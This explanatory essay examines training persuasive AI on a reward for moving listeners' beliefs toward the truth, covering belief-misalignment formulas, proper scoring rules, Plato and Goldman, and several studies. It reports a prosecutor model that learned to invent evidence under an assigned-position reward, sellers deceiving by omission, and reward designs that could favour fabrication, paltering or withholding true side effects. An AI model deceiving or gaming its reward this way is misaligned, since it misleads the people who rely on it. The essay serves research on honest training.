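# Moving beliefs toward truth as a training target for persuasive AI

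## What it means to reward an AI for moving people toward the truth

A persuasive AI is a system, now usually a chatbot built on a large language model, that changes what people think by talking with them. Its developers normally decide in advance what it should persuade people to do, such as buy a product, vote for a candidate or book an appointment. They could instead train it to make people's beliefs more accurate, whichever way those beliefs have to move.

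Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, is safe for her daughter. The chatbot's developers may have chosen the answer "safe" and rewarded the chatbot in training whenever a listener came to believe that answer more strongly. Or they may have rewarded it whenever a listener came closer to the correct answer, whatever that was. The vaccine is safe, so both kinds of training might produce the same conversation here, but they might produce different ones on a question where the developers chose a wrong answer.

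Researchers have already tested chatbots that were told which position to argue. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 930 vaccine-hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to "very effectively persuade" parents to have their child vaccinated against HPV, but told the parents they would be talking to a neutral AI. A few minutes of conversation raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with parents who received no message. Reading official health material worked at least as well, and the chatbots' effect had disappeared 15 days later. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) reports similar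 results for the journal version of the trial, which had nearly 1,300 participants. The model argued for vaccination because it was instructed to. Training it on the parents' reactions would have gone further, because training changes a model's habits.

### How the two rewards differ

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influencing someone through their thinking or decision-making, in a way they could in principle resist. This definition covers sound argument and trickery, but not coercion.

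Training a persuader requires measuring how much it changes a listener's beliefs. The usual measure is credence, which is how strongly a person believes a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. If the listener is a mother whose credence in "this vaccine is safe" rises from 0.5 to 0.8, her belief shift is 0.3. In most training, the listener is a second language model, because it costs little and can take part in any number of conversations.

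In reinforcement learning, the model produces a large number of conversations, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make conversations like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns from these scores rather than from demonstrations of how to persuade, so it picks up whatever habits raised them, including habits its developers never thought of.

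An assigned-position reward rises when the listener moves toward a position chosen in advance. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used one in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their model played the prosecutor in criminal trials heard at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A second model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for keeping to the required format. It did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty. Over 100 steps of training with a juror that was hard to persuade, the prosecutor went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six.

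A truth-directed reward rises when the listener's beliefs move closer to the true answer. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, built the measure that such a reward needs. When a seller describes a house to a buyer, for example, they measure how far the buyer's beliefs are from the facts before and after the conversation, and take the difference. In training, they penalized any drift away from the facts, and reversing the sign of that penalty gives a reward for movement toward them. They also tried measuring only how much the buyer's beliefs had changed, but note that a large change could mean the buyer had learned a lot or had been badly misled.

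The same idea works without a conversation. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), a model reasons about which image is the correct choice, and a second model reads that reasoning with the final answer removed. The first model earns extra reward when the second model gives the correct image a probability above one half.

When the mother moves from 0.5 to 0.8 on "safe", both rewards can give the chatbot the same 0.3. But suppose she also has a credence of only 0.2 that the injection can make a teenager faint. This claim is true, and in one of the trial's sample conversations GPT-4o told a parent so. If the chatbot raises her credence in it to 0.8, it gains 0.6 under a truth-directed reward. Under a reward for "safe" it gains nothing, and it loses something if the news about fainting makes her more nervous. Over thousands of conversations, this difference could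 teach the model not to mention fainting.

A second difference is that a truth-directed reward can only work for questions that have a correct answer, while an assigned-position reward can be used for anything a person might think, want or do. Sehgal and colleagues measured the intention to vaccinate, which is neither true nor false. To use a truth-directed reward, designers must first turn "should I vaccinate my daughter?" into questions about safety, effectiveness and risk, and leave the decision to the parent.

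### Four things that come apart

People who ask for an honest chatbot may want any of four things: that its statements are true, that it says what it believes, that its listener ends up with true beliefs, or that the listener reaches those beliefs through good reasons. Each of these can hold while the others fail, and a truth-directed reward in its simplest form measures only the listener's final beliefs.

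During the pandemic, one of the most viewed links on Facebook was an accurate newspaper story about a doctor who died shortly after a COVID-19 vaccination. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who estimated that vaccine-sceptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as flagged posts. Falsehoods were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" whenever anyone asks whether the vaccine is safe, but opens its conversation with a frightened parent by telling the doctor's story. Everything it says is true, yet it has conveyed the opposite of its own view, and the parent has drawn a false conclusion from a single death. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and it is hard to detect with a standard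 that assesses each statement separately, like the one Evans and colleagues proposed for AI in 2021.

People's judgments of deception seem to track the effect on the listener more closely than the number of false statements. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in 60 model-written dialogues. The ratings correlated at 0.79 with the listener-based measure and at 0.61 with the number of false statements. The sample was small and the listeners were themselves models, but the difference is in the direction the doctor's story suggests.

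Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs, and Jones and Bergen review that dispute without trying to settle it. For most purposes, a modest substitute for testing sincerity is to ask the model separately whether its claim is true. Wei and colleagues ran this test on their prosecutor model. In one case, the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for murdering Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the model claimed that no one had reported seeing a phantom that night, which the evidence on record did not support. The researchers put invented claims like this one back to the model and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. When the model said a claim was not true, they called it deception. When the model accepted its own invention, it was sincere in this thin sense, but the claim still had no basis and gave jurors no good reason to believe it. Versions of the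 model from later in training were worse at spotting the same inventions, so by this test training made the model more sincere about those claims without making them any truer.

A speaker can also tell people the truth without being sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discuss Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution from biologists' books without believing it. Her pupils still hear the truth, and many philosophers think they come to know it, because the biologists knew it.

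**True beliefs.** Suppose the chatbot tells the mother that her own paediatrician has just had his three daughters vaccinated. It has made this up and would admit it if asked. She concludes, correctly, that the vaccine is safe. The statement was false and insincere, and it gave her no good reason for her belief, yet a simple reward for moving beliefs toward the truth gives this conversation full marks. Researchers face the same problem when they train a model on its own answers. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) points out that a reward for correct outcomes also rewards lucky guesses.

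**Good reasons.** Suppose instead that the chatbot shows her an early trial of some new vaccine. She checks the size of the groups, compares side effects with the placebo and decides, sensibly, that the vaccine is probably harmless. The trial was a fluke, and larger ones later find a real danger. She reasoned well and ended up wrong. A truth-directed reward that used the later finding would mark the chatbot down for an honest conversation. (Had the chatbot invented the trial and its numbers, her reasoning would have been just as careful, and it would have been the only one of the four left standing.)

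A reward for moving people toward the truth can penalize honest argument when good evidence happens to mislead, and it can reward fabrication, such as inventing a paediatrician to support a true claim. The fabrication should worry a designer more. Good evidence points the right way more often than not, so honest argument should earn a decent reward over many conversations. But averaging over conversations doesn't discourage fabrication, because the AI is rewarded whenever an invented expert moves someone toward the truth.

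### From the law courts of Athens to AI safety

Philosophers have distinguished persuading people from teaching them since at least Plato's *Gorgias*. In the dialogue, Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, agrees with Socrates that belief can be false but knowledge cannot, so believing something must differ from having learned it. Since people who have learned and people who merely believe have both been persuaded, Socrates concludes that one form of persuasion gives knowledge and another gives only belief. Gorgias agrees that rhetoric in the law courts gives only belief. Socrates adds a practical reason, which is that an orator could not teach a crowd in court about such important matters "in a short while", and a three-minute conversation with a chatbot is also short.

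Gorgias boasts that he has often used rhetoric alone to persuade patients to take medicine or undergo surgery after their doctor had failed to convince them. If the doctor was right, the patients were better off for listening to Gorgias. The vaccine chatbot is a modern version of this case. The case is awkward for Socrates because Gorgias got a better result than the doctor without knowing any medicine.

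In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates distinguishes true belief from knowledge using the example of judges who hear about a robbery they did not witness, from speakers whose time is limited by a water clock. Even if the speakers persuade them of what really happened, he says, the judges "judge without knowledge". An AI rewarded for moving people toward the truth would earn full reward for the same persuasion, because the judges end up with true beliefs.

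AI researchers came to the subject with a different worry, that persuasive skill would grow faster than any concern for truth. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay for people working on AI safety, Barnes (2021) gave an economic reason. A company can train a model to persuade just by asking people whether they feel persuaded, but training it to explain things correctly requires experts who can check the explanations. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute chats with listeners paid $20 an hour. Barnes called the essay's probabilities "very made-up" and rated the danger at perhaps a tenth of that from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The cost estimate now looks high, since Wei and colleagues used a model instead of paid listeners.

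Barnes wanted AI companies to close this gap by working on truthfulness, and to avoid tuning models to whatever pleases customers. Rewarding a model for the accuracy of its listener's beliefs is one way to follow that advice while still training the model to persuade.

### What is true, who says so, and by what means

A truth-directed reward needs a truth label for every question, meaning the answer that the training process treats as true. For the safety of an established vaccine, the label can be based on large trials. A reader who replied to Barnes's essay thought correctness would be hardest to judge in philosophy, where it is as easy as in any other field to ask people whether an argument persuaded them, but nobody can say what would make it correct. Much of what people argue about is harder to label than vaccine safety but easier than philosophy.

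A person or institution, the certifier, also has to set the label and change it when it turns out to be wrong. If the certifier is mistaken, the chatbot trains on an assigned position while everyone involved thinks it is training on the truth. Barnes anticipated a version of this in one of the essay's gloomier scenarios, in which technology companies use AI to counter disinformation, measure how well each reply works, and end up optimising for persuasion toward whatever "experts" and "authorities" currently hold. Jones and Bergen similarly acknowledge that what researchers in their own field count as true is provisional and probably carries the researchers' biases.

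The remaining question is how the AI changes people's beliefs. In the vaccine trial, parents' intention to vaccinate was higher after conversations that talked more about trusted experts and lower after conversations that included more evidence. Sehgal and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since parents with more doubts may have asked for more evidence. But if evidence were less persuasive, a reward based only on the listener's final belief would teach a model to use less of it. Jones and Bergen define manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides, which does not require that the person end up wrong. By this definition, a chatbot could manipulate a mother into a correct belief about the vaccine by covertly exploiting a weakness in her judgment.

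## How the reward is calculated

To reward a chatbot for making a listener's beliefs more accurate, a designer first lists the claims that matter and assigns 1 to each true claim and 0 to each false one. The designer records the listener's credence in each claim before and after the conversation, then adds up how far the credences are from the assigned values at each point. The reward is the amount by which that total fell.

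Abdulhai and colleagues put these steps into a formula for what they call belief misalignment, which rises when the listener gets further from the truth:

R = (1/n) × ( ‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁ )

Here φ (the Greek letter phi) is the list of correct answers, one 0 or 1 per claim. The list b₀ holds the listener's credences before the speaker's first utterance, bₙ holds them after the last, and n is the number of utterances the speaker made. The double bars with a small 1 mean: subtract one list from the other claim by claim, drop any minus signs, and add up what is left. Mathematicians call this the linear, or absolute, distance. A truth-directed reward is the same formula with its sign reversed:

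Reward = −R = (1/n) × ( ‖φ − b₀‖₁ − ‖φ − bₙ‖₁ )

In one of the paper's sample conversations, a buyer first believes that a house is big, has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and is in a quiet neighbourhood. The house has no garage or basement, so the buyer is wrong about two of the five features. The seller answers every question truthfully, and the buyer ends up wrong about none of them. The paper divides the change of −2 in wrong beliefs by three utterances, which gives a misalignment of −0.67 and a truth-directed reward of 0.67. The buyer then decides not to visit the house, which does not affect the score.

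### Goldman's veritism

Philosophers proposed a version of this measure before it was used to train chatbots. Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, a paper drawn mostly from the book *Knowledge in a Social World*, proposed judging social practices by whether they leave people believing more truths. Goldman called this approach veritistic and preferred it to judging practices by how much agreement they produce, since a consensus that the earth is flat would not be an intellectual achievement. In Goldman's example, a person's credence in a claim rises from 0.40 to 0.80, which is a gain of 0.40 in "truth-possession" if the claim is true and a loss if it is false.

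Goldman's gain equals the reduction in linear distance from the correct answer. When a claim is true, raising credence from 0.40 to 0.80 reduces that distance from 0.60 to 0.20, a gain of 0.40.

Goldman also averaged over people. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, retells an example with four people whose credences in a true claim start at 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 and end at 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. The average rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice scores 0.20, even though the third person has become less sure of the truth. Training a chatbot involves the same averaging over many more conversations, and a model can score well overall while misleading some listeners.

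Goldman and the mathematician Moshe Shaked proved that evidence moves a listener toward the truth on average if the listener meets two conditions. The listener must know how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and must revise credences by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. This result counts in favour of the measure, because a chatbot that gave such a listener good evidence could expect a positive reward without using tricks. Goldman conceded that few people can judge those likelihoods correctly, and the theorem does not guarantee this result for a listener who overrates the chatbot's reliability.

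Goldman wanted to score practices so he could compare those that already existed or that someone might propose. When a designer instead trains a model on the score, quirks of the measure that hardly matter to a philosopher can shape the model's habits.

### Three facts about a house

The house is big, has no garage and is in a quiet neighbourhood, so the correct answers for these three features are 1, 0 and 1. A buyer who knows nothing about the house starts with a credence of 0.5 in each feature. The seller can give an honest account or a sales pitch claiming that the house has everything, including a garage.

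| | Big (true) | Garage (false) | Quiet (true) | Distance from truth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
| After an honest account | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| After a sales pitch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The sales pitch receives a positive reward even though it creates a false belief. It gains 0.4 for the size of the house and 0.4 for the quiet neighbourhood, and loses 0.4 for the invented garage, for a total of 0.4.

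How much this matters depends on how often the model gives an honest account. The honest account earns three times as much as the pitch, and common training methods compare conversations with one another, so a model that produces both will learn to favor the honest account. But if the model seldom gives an honest account, the pitch may be the best thing it has tried, and training will reinforce the lie along with the two truths. An assigned-position reward for making the buyer believe in all three features would favor the pitch even when the model produces both, because the pitch would earn 1.2 and the honest account 0.4.

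The factor 1/n can make the problem worse because it favours sellers who use fewer utterances. If the honest account takes four utterances and the pitch takes one, the honest seller earns 0.3 after the division, while the pitch still earns 0.4. Dividing by the number of utterances is reasonable when comparing how deceptive long and short conversations are, but a designer could leave it out of the reward. Another fix is to count every move away from the truth double, which reduces the pitch's total to zero but would also double the penalty when honest evidence happens to mislead.

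### Which claims count, and how much

If the designer forgets to list the garage, the honest account and the pitch both get a reward of 0.8, because the reward doesn't penalize a seller for lying about anything that isn't on the list.

The list also has to include what listeners will infer. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly concludes that it also has many bedrooms. The reward would reflect this error only if bedrooms were on the list. The researchers also describe a small house that does have many bedrooms. If the seller lies and calls it big, the buyer may correctly infer that it has many bedrooms, so a designer who listed only bedrooms would reward the lie. They left such connections between features out of their experiments because human raters would have found the deception hard to judge.

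A longer list creates the problem of trivial truths. Suppose the designer gives credit for any true claim the seller gets across. The buyer has no opinion on whether the door handles are brass, whether the previous owner was called Martin, or whether the boiler is on the left of the sink. Raising the buyer's credence in each of these three truths from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 1.2, as much as the whole honest account above. According to Olsson, Goldman's answer was that a belief has value only when it answers a question that interests the person. Under that rule, the seller earns nothing for the claim about the door handles unless the buyer asked about them.

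Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, use a narrower version of the same idea. They ask a model to write a paragraph about a question from a trivia dataset, then score how well a reader of the paragraph answers that one question, so padding the paragraph with other facts brings no extra reward.

A more flexible solution is to weight each error by the importance of the claim before adding the errors up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives the example of someone who puts less weight on the number of blades of grass on a lawn than on the fundamental constants of the universe, because they care less about it. The buyer could supply the weights for the house, but for a vaccine somebody has to decide how much a mistake about fainting counts relative to a mistake about cancer, which is a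 value judgment that no trial can settle.

The formula counts only changes in belief, so a speaker who leaves a listener's existing mistake uncorrected loses nothing except the reward for correcting it. In another of Abdulhai and colleagues' sample conversations, a charity worker talks a donor into giving $1.50 without telling a lie. The donor believes throughout that the charity has already helped 100 children, which is false, and the worker never corrects this. The researchers present the conversation as deception by omission, and its misalignment score is 0.25, on the deceptive side. But the false belief about the 100 children added nothing to that score, which came entirely from two other beliefs that changed.

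### When to measure belief, and in whom

In one of those two changes, the donor ends the conversation disbelieving that the charity plans a community kitchen in Kenya, even though the charity worker has described the kitchen truthfully and at length. A language model estimated the donor's beliefs, with no human donor involved, and it seems to have got this one wrong. In training, an error like this would have penalized the persuading model for telling the truth.

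The choice of listener can also change which speaker looks best. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares six persuaders on 27 debate propositions, using three simulated listeners: two language models and one built on a Bayesian network, an explicit model of how some beliefs affect others. A persuader that used only trivial arguments ranked first with one language model, second with the other and last with the Bayesian network. A truth-directed reward calculated from either language model could therefore be high for arguments that would not persuade a more careful listener.

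Designers must also decide how finely to record belief. In Abdulhai and colleagues' sample conversations, the listener's belief in each feature is either 0 or 1. A scale this coarse misses a buyer's move from 0.6 to 0.9 and records a move from 0.45 to 0.55 as a complete change.

The formula needs only two measurements, one at the start and one at the end. A designer can also measure after every utterance and reward each step, which makes it possible to identify which utterances helped. The total reward is the same, because every intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once, so a speaker gains nothing by misleading the listener first and correcting the mistake later. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use step-by-step rewards for persuasion in general. After each turn, they ask the listener model three questions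 and read its beliefs from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. They argue that a single reward at the end gives too little information about which moves worked.

None of these measurements shows whether a belief lasts. In the vaccine trial, calculating the reward at the end of the chat would have rewarded a change that soon disappeared. Scoring beliefs two weeks later would give better evidence of learning, but it requires real people and makes training much slower.

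Some designs leave out the starting measurement. The listener reward in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* uses only the listener's final probability, with a cut-off at 0.5. A given listener's starting credence is fixed, so leaving it out doesn't change which conversation scores best. Because of the cut-off, though, a speaker who moves a sceptic from 0.1 to 0.4 on a true claim gets no reward, whereas the formula above would give 0.3.

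### Why linear distance rewards overconfidence

The house seller knows the facts, so there is no harm in making the buyer as sure of them as possible. A chatbot often has only evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a claim at 70%, meaning that of all the claims with evidence this good, 70% turn out to be true. Call the listener's final credence p. If the claim is true, the distance from the truth is 1 − p. If it is false, the distance is p. The expected distance is therefore

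0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.7 − 0.4p

The expected distance falls steadily as p rises and is lowest at p = 1. A listener with the justified credence of 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42, and a listener who is certain has 0.30. So the chatbot earns an extra 0.12, on average, for talking someone out of doubts they ought to have, even if all its labels are correct. Over ten such claims, the certain listener is completely wrong about three, for a total distance of 3, while the listener at 0.7 is partly wrong about all ten, for a total of 4.2.

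Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting their real probability gives forecasters the best possible expected score. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives linear distance as an example of an improper rule. Under this rule, the best report is 1 if the real probability is above one half and 0 if it is below. If the evidence supports a probability of 51%, certainty therefore has the highest expected reward.

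The rule can also reward a chatbot for persuading someone to reject every possible answer to a question. Suppose a house dates from the 1960s, the 1970s or the 1980s, and nobody knows which. A buyer who gives each decade a credence of one third has a total distance of 4/3. A buyer who gives all three a credence of zero has a distance of 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* calculates for any three such options. A chatbot with no information could therefore earn a third of a point by convincing the first buyer that the house was built in none of these decades.

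Squaring each distance before adding removes the incentive to exaggerate: for the 70% claim, expected squared error is lowest at exactly p = 0.7.

Band and colleagues trained their model with another proper rule, the logarithmic score. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. This heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. For a claim that has a 70% chance of being true, raising the reader's probability from 0.7 to 0.99 more than doubles the expected penalty, from 0.61 to 1.39. The penalty is infinite if the reader gives the correct answer a probability of zero. Readers sometimes did this, so the researchers dropped the logarithmic score when they evaluated the finished model.

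Brehmer and Gneiting also describe a general method for turning an improper rule into a proper one. Applying it to linear distance gives a rule that scores only whether the listener's belief is on the correct side of 0.5. The new rule doesn't reward exaggeration, but it gives a belief of 0.51 the same score as one of 0.99, so it gives the chatbot no incentive to convey how strong the evidence is. Recording beliefs only as 0 or 1 has much the same effect.

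Weighting claims by importance can make the reward favor exaggeration again. Fixed weights are harmless with squared error, but the philosopher Ben Levinstein pointed out that a claim's importance sometimes depends on whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his proof that a score with such weights is no longer strictly proper. Suppose a designer wants the chatbot to be careful about serious risks, and so makes errors about a dangerous side effect count ten times as much if the side effect is real. If the evidence puts the probability of the side effect at 20%, the chatbot does best under squared error by raising a parent's credence to about 71%.

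### Accurate beliefs and full disclosure

A designer could reward a chatbot for telling the listener everything relevant it knows, rather than for making the listener's beliefs accurate. Economists have worked out when the two rewards are equivalent.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the result honestly. If the investigation were thorough, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so after a "guilty" result she puts the probability of guilt at one half and convicts.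 She therefore convicts 60% of defendants.

Now suppose the prosecutor's reward depends on how much more accurate the judge's beliefs become. With linear distance, the judge's expected error starts at 0.42. The slanted investigation reduces it to 0.30 and earns 0.12, while the thorough one reduces it to zero and earns 0.42. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is the speaker's best policy when the speaker's payoff is convex in the listener's beliefs, which roughly means that the speaker earns more on average from a listener who is sure than from one who is undecided. With a rational listener, a reward for accuracy is convex under both linear distance and squared error.

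An assigned-position reward gives no such assurance. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, analyse an AI that has the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and whose goal is to get a rational listener to guess "yes" to as many as possible. If the questions are independent, the listener gets no more answers right, on average, than by guessing without the AI. For example, a buyer guessing whether a house has three features, each with a 50% chance of being present, would average 1.5 correct answers out of 3. An AI rewarded for accurate guesses would tell the buyer all three answers. If the answers are related, the listener can learn a little from the AI, but the listener's score rises by at most half. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trains language models in games of this type with a reward based on how much the speaker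 gains from persuasion. Like the truth-directed reward, this reward compares the result with a starting benchmark, but it measures the speaker's payoff instead of the listener's accuracy.

These results assume that the listener is rational and that the speaker cannot lie. Without those assumptions, disclosure can make the listener's beliefs less accurate. Suppose the house seller knows that a neighbour once complained about noise. The area is quiet, but the buyer overreacts to the complaint, and the buyer's credence in "quiet" drops from 0.9 to 0.6. A reward for disclosure would favour mentioning the complaint, but a truth-directed reward subtracts 0.3 for mentioning it, so over many conversations the seller learns to leave it out.

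Rewarding disclosure doesn't guarantee that the buyer ends up with accurate beliefs. A seller who hands over a 200-page survey has disclosed everything, but the buyer may still wrongly believe the house has a garage. To check that the chatbot left nothing out, the designer also needs to know what information it had. This is easy when the program supplied five facts about a house and much harder when the chatbot was trained on most of the internet.

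## What happened when models were trained on a listener's accuracy

Abdulhai and colleagues used their formula to train a model that sells houses, and tested it on buyers that were also language models. The buyers learned more about the house from the trained model than from an ordinary chat model, but the published scores make it hard to tell how much they learned. A year earlier, two other groups had trained models on similar rewards, using trivia questions, and both tested their models on people.

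### Four tasks and a simulated listener

Abdulhai and colleagues wrote four tasks in which one speaker knows something the other doesn't. A seller wants a buyer to come to a house showing, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy, and a charity worker asks a donor to give up some of a $2 bonus. Each of these speakers knows five facts and can state, deny or skip any of them. The fourth task is a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide books, hats and balls, neither knowing how much the other values each item. Language models play both sides for up to ten rounds, and the listener gets no warning to expect lies. After each utterance, the researchers ask a language model to guess what the listener now believes about each fact.

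Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deception, the highest of the five measures the researchers tried. A measure of only how far the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction, reached 0.738. With 60 conversations, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.79 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the sample is too small to show that comparing beliefs with the truth improved the measure. The raters were also judging the speaker, and nobody measured what the raters themselves came to believe about the house.

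The researchers then scored eight existing models on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Some were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and suit human raters. Instruction tuning didn't reliably make the models more honest. In the house task, the larger of two Llama models (a family made by Meta) scored 0.20 before instruction tuning and 0.67 after it. In the nutrition task, the smaller one improved from 0.44 to 0.13.

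In the house task, the larger instruction-tuned Llama scored worse when told to be honest (0.75) than when told to lie (0.47). With no instruction about honesty, it scored 0.68. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a model told to be honest may add too many disclaimers. That is possible, but the listener is supposed to believe nearly everything it hears, so an honest seller should leave it better informed than a lying one. The score may therefore reflect something besides honesty.

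### Training the seller

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 9,700 house conversations and kept another 2,400 for testing. (The model is listed as the plain version in the main text but as an instruction-tuned version in the appendix.) They first trained the model to imitate example conversations, then applied several methods of training on scores. The most successful was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the model in small steps.

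The best run penalized belief misalignment and nothing else, which in effect is a truth-directed reward.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, 8 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Instruction-tuned model, 70 billion parameters, told to be honest | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Trained to imitate examples | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
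| Trained with KTO on task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained with KTO on misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Trained with PPO on misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO trains a model on conversations marked as good or bad. The task reward scores how well the conversation served the seller's goal.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that PPO cut misalignment without a significant sacrifice in task performance. But task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, a drop of about a quarter, which would probably matter to a company selling houses. It isn't clear that training for honesty caused the drop. The KTO run that was trained only for task reward also scored 0.40, so something about the training may have hurt performance whatever the goal. Imitating filtered examples halved misalignment compared with the instruction-tuned model and barely reduced task reward.

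The model may also have learned about only one particular house. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the seller's facts as "fixed when generating conversations", and they count possible conversations by multiplying buyers' preferences, sellers' styles and sellers' choices about each fact, with no factor for different houses. One of their sample conversations does use a different house, so the facts may have varied. If they didn't, rewarding the model for moving the buyer toward the truth was the same as rewarding it for arguing an assigned position, that there's a garage and no backyard, which happened to be true. Testing the model on houses with other features would show whether it had learned to move buyers toward the truth or only to argue that position.

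### What a score of 0.11 means

Before any rescaling, the formula gives zero when a buyer's accuracy stays the same and a negative number when it improves. The published scores run from 0 to 1, and Abdulhai and colleagues don't give the conversion, so a reader has to work out which score means "no change".

According to an appendix, raw scores in the house task generally lie between −1 and 0.5. A conversation that changed nothing would score 0.67 if the researchers rescaled this range to run from 0 to 1, or 0.5 if they rescaled a range centered on zero, such as the formula's theoretical range. The trained seller's 0.11 is far below both, so its buyers very probably moved toward the truth. The instruction-tuned seller's 0.49 would mean that its buyers learned a little under the first scaling, or ended about as accurate as they began under the second.

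This changes how to read the paper's main result, a 77.6% reduction in deception. That figure is the drop from 0.49 to 0.11, divided by 0.49. If "no change" is at 0.5 or higher, the instruction-tuned seller wasn't misleading its buyers on average in the first place, and the percentage is as meaningless as saying that 10°C is twice as warm as 5°C. The paper's abstract also gives a 43% deception rate for models trained on human feedback, as does the abstract of *Deception in Dialogue*, a version of the same work listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR. That figure probably comes from the average misalignment score across the four tasks, which is 0.43, and it isn't the share of conversations in which a model deceived someone.

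The scores can be read a third way. The project's web page, *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, defines misalignment as the gap between the listener's beliefs and the truth over the whole conversation, and doesn't mention subtracting the gap at the start. One of the paper's examples fits that definition better than it fits the formula. A shop assistant is selling a laptop without a touchscreen. When the customer asks about the screen, the assistant talks about a "streamlined interface" and never tells an outright lie. The customer ends up wrong about three of the laptop's five features, and the paper gives the conversation a score of 0.6, or three divided by five. The assistant spoke seven times, so the formula could have given at most three divided by seven, or 0.43.

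If the training results used this version, the trained seller's buyers were wrong about roughly one feature in nine, and the instruction-tuned seller's buyers were wrong about half. Whether either group had moved toward the truth would then depend on what they believed at the start, though buyers who began by guessing would have been wrong about half the features.

On any of these readings, the trained seller did better than the ordinary one, and its buyers probably ended up closer to the truth than they began. The size of the gain is much less certain. On the first reading, 0.11 is equivalent to correcting about 0.84 of a feature per utterance. A seller could sustain that rate for six utterances only if the buyer started out wrong about all five features, so most of the trained seller's conversations must have been short. It may have learned to list the facts immediately, since dividing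 the reward by the number of utterances encourages that.

Abdulhai and colleagues did not test the trained seller on people. The two earlier projects did include tests on people, but on a simpler problem.

### Answers that sound as sure as they should

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) set out to fix a common fault in chatbots, which sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Some models invented personal experiences to support an answer, such as having seen a film in the theatre.

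The researchers had a model answer about 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model, playing the listener, then estimated how likely it was to accept each answer. The researchers told it to ignore what it knew, so that it would judge by how confident the answer sounded. It did this badly, so they blanked out the answer itself and left only the wording around it.

The two best outcomes, ranked equally, were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that the listener rejected. A right answer that the listener rejected was worse, and a wrong answer that the listener accepted was worst. The training made responses with better outcomes more likely and those with worse outcomes less likely. This is a coarse truth-directed reward for the claim "this answer is correct", with belief recorded as yes or no and an extra penalty for misplaced trust.

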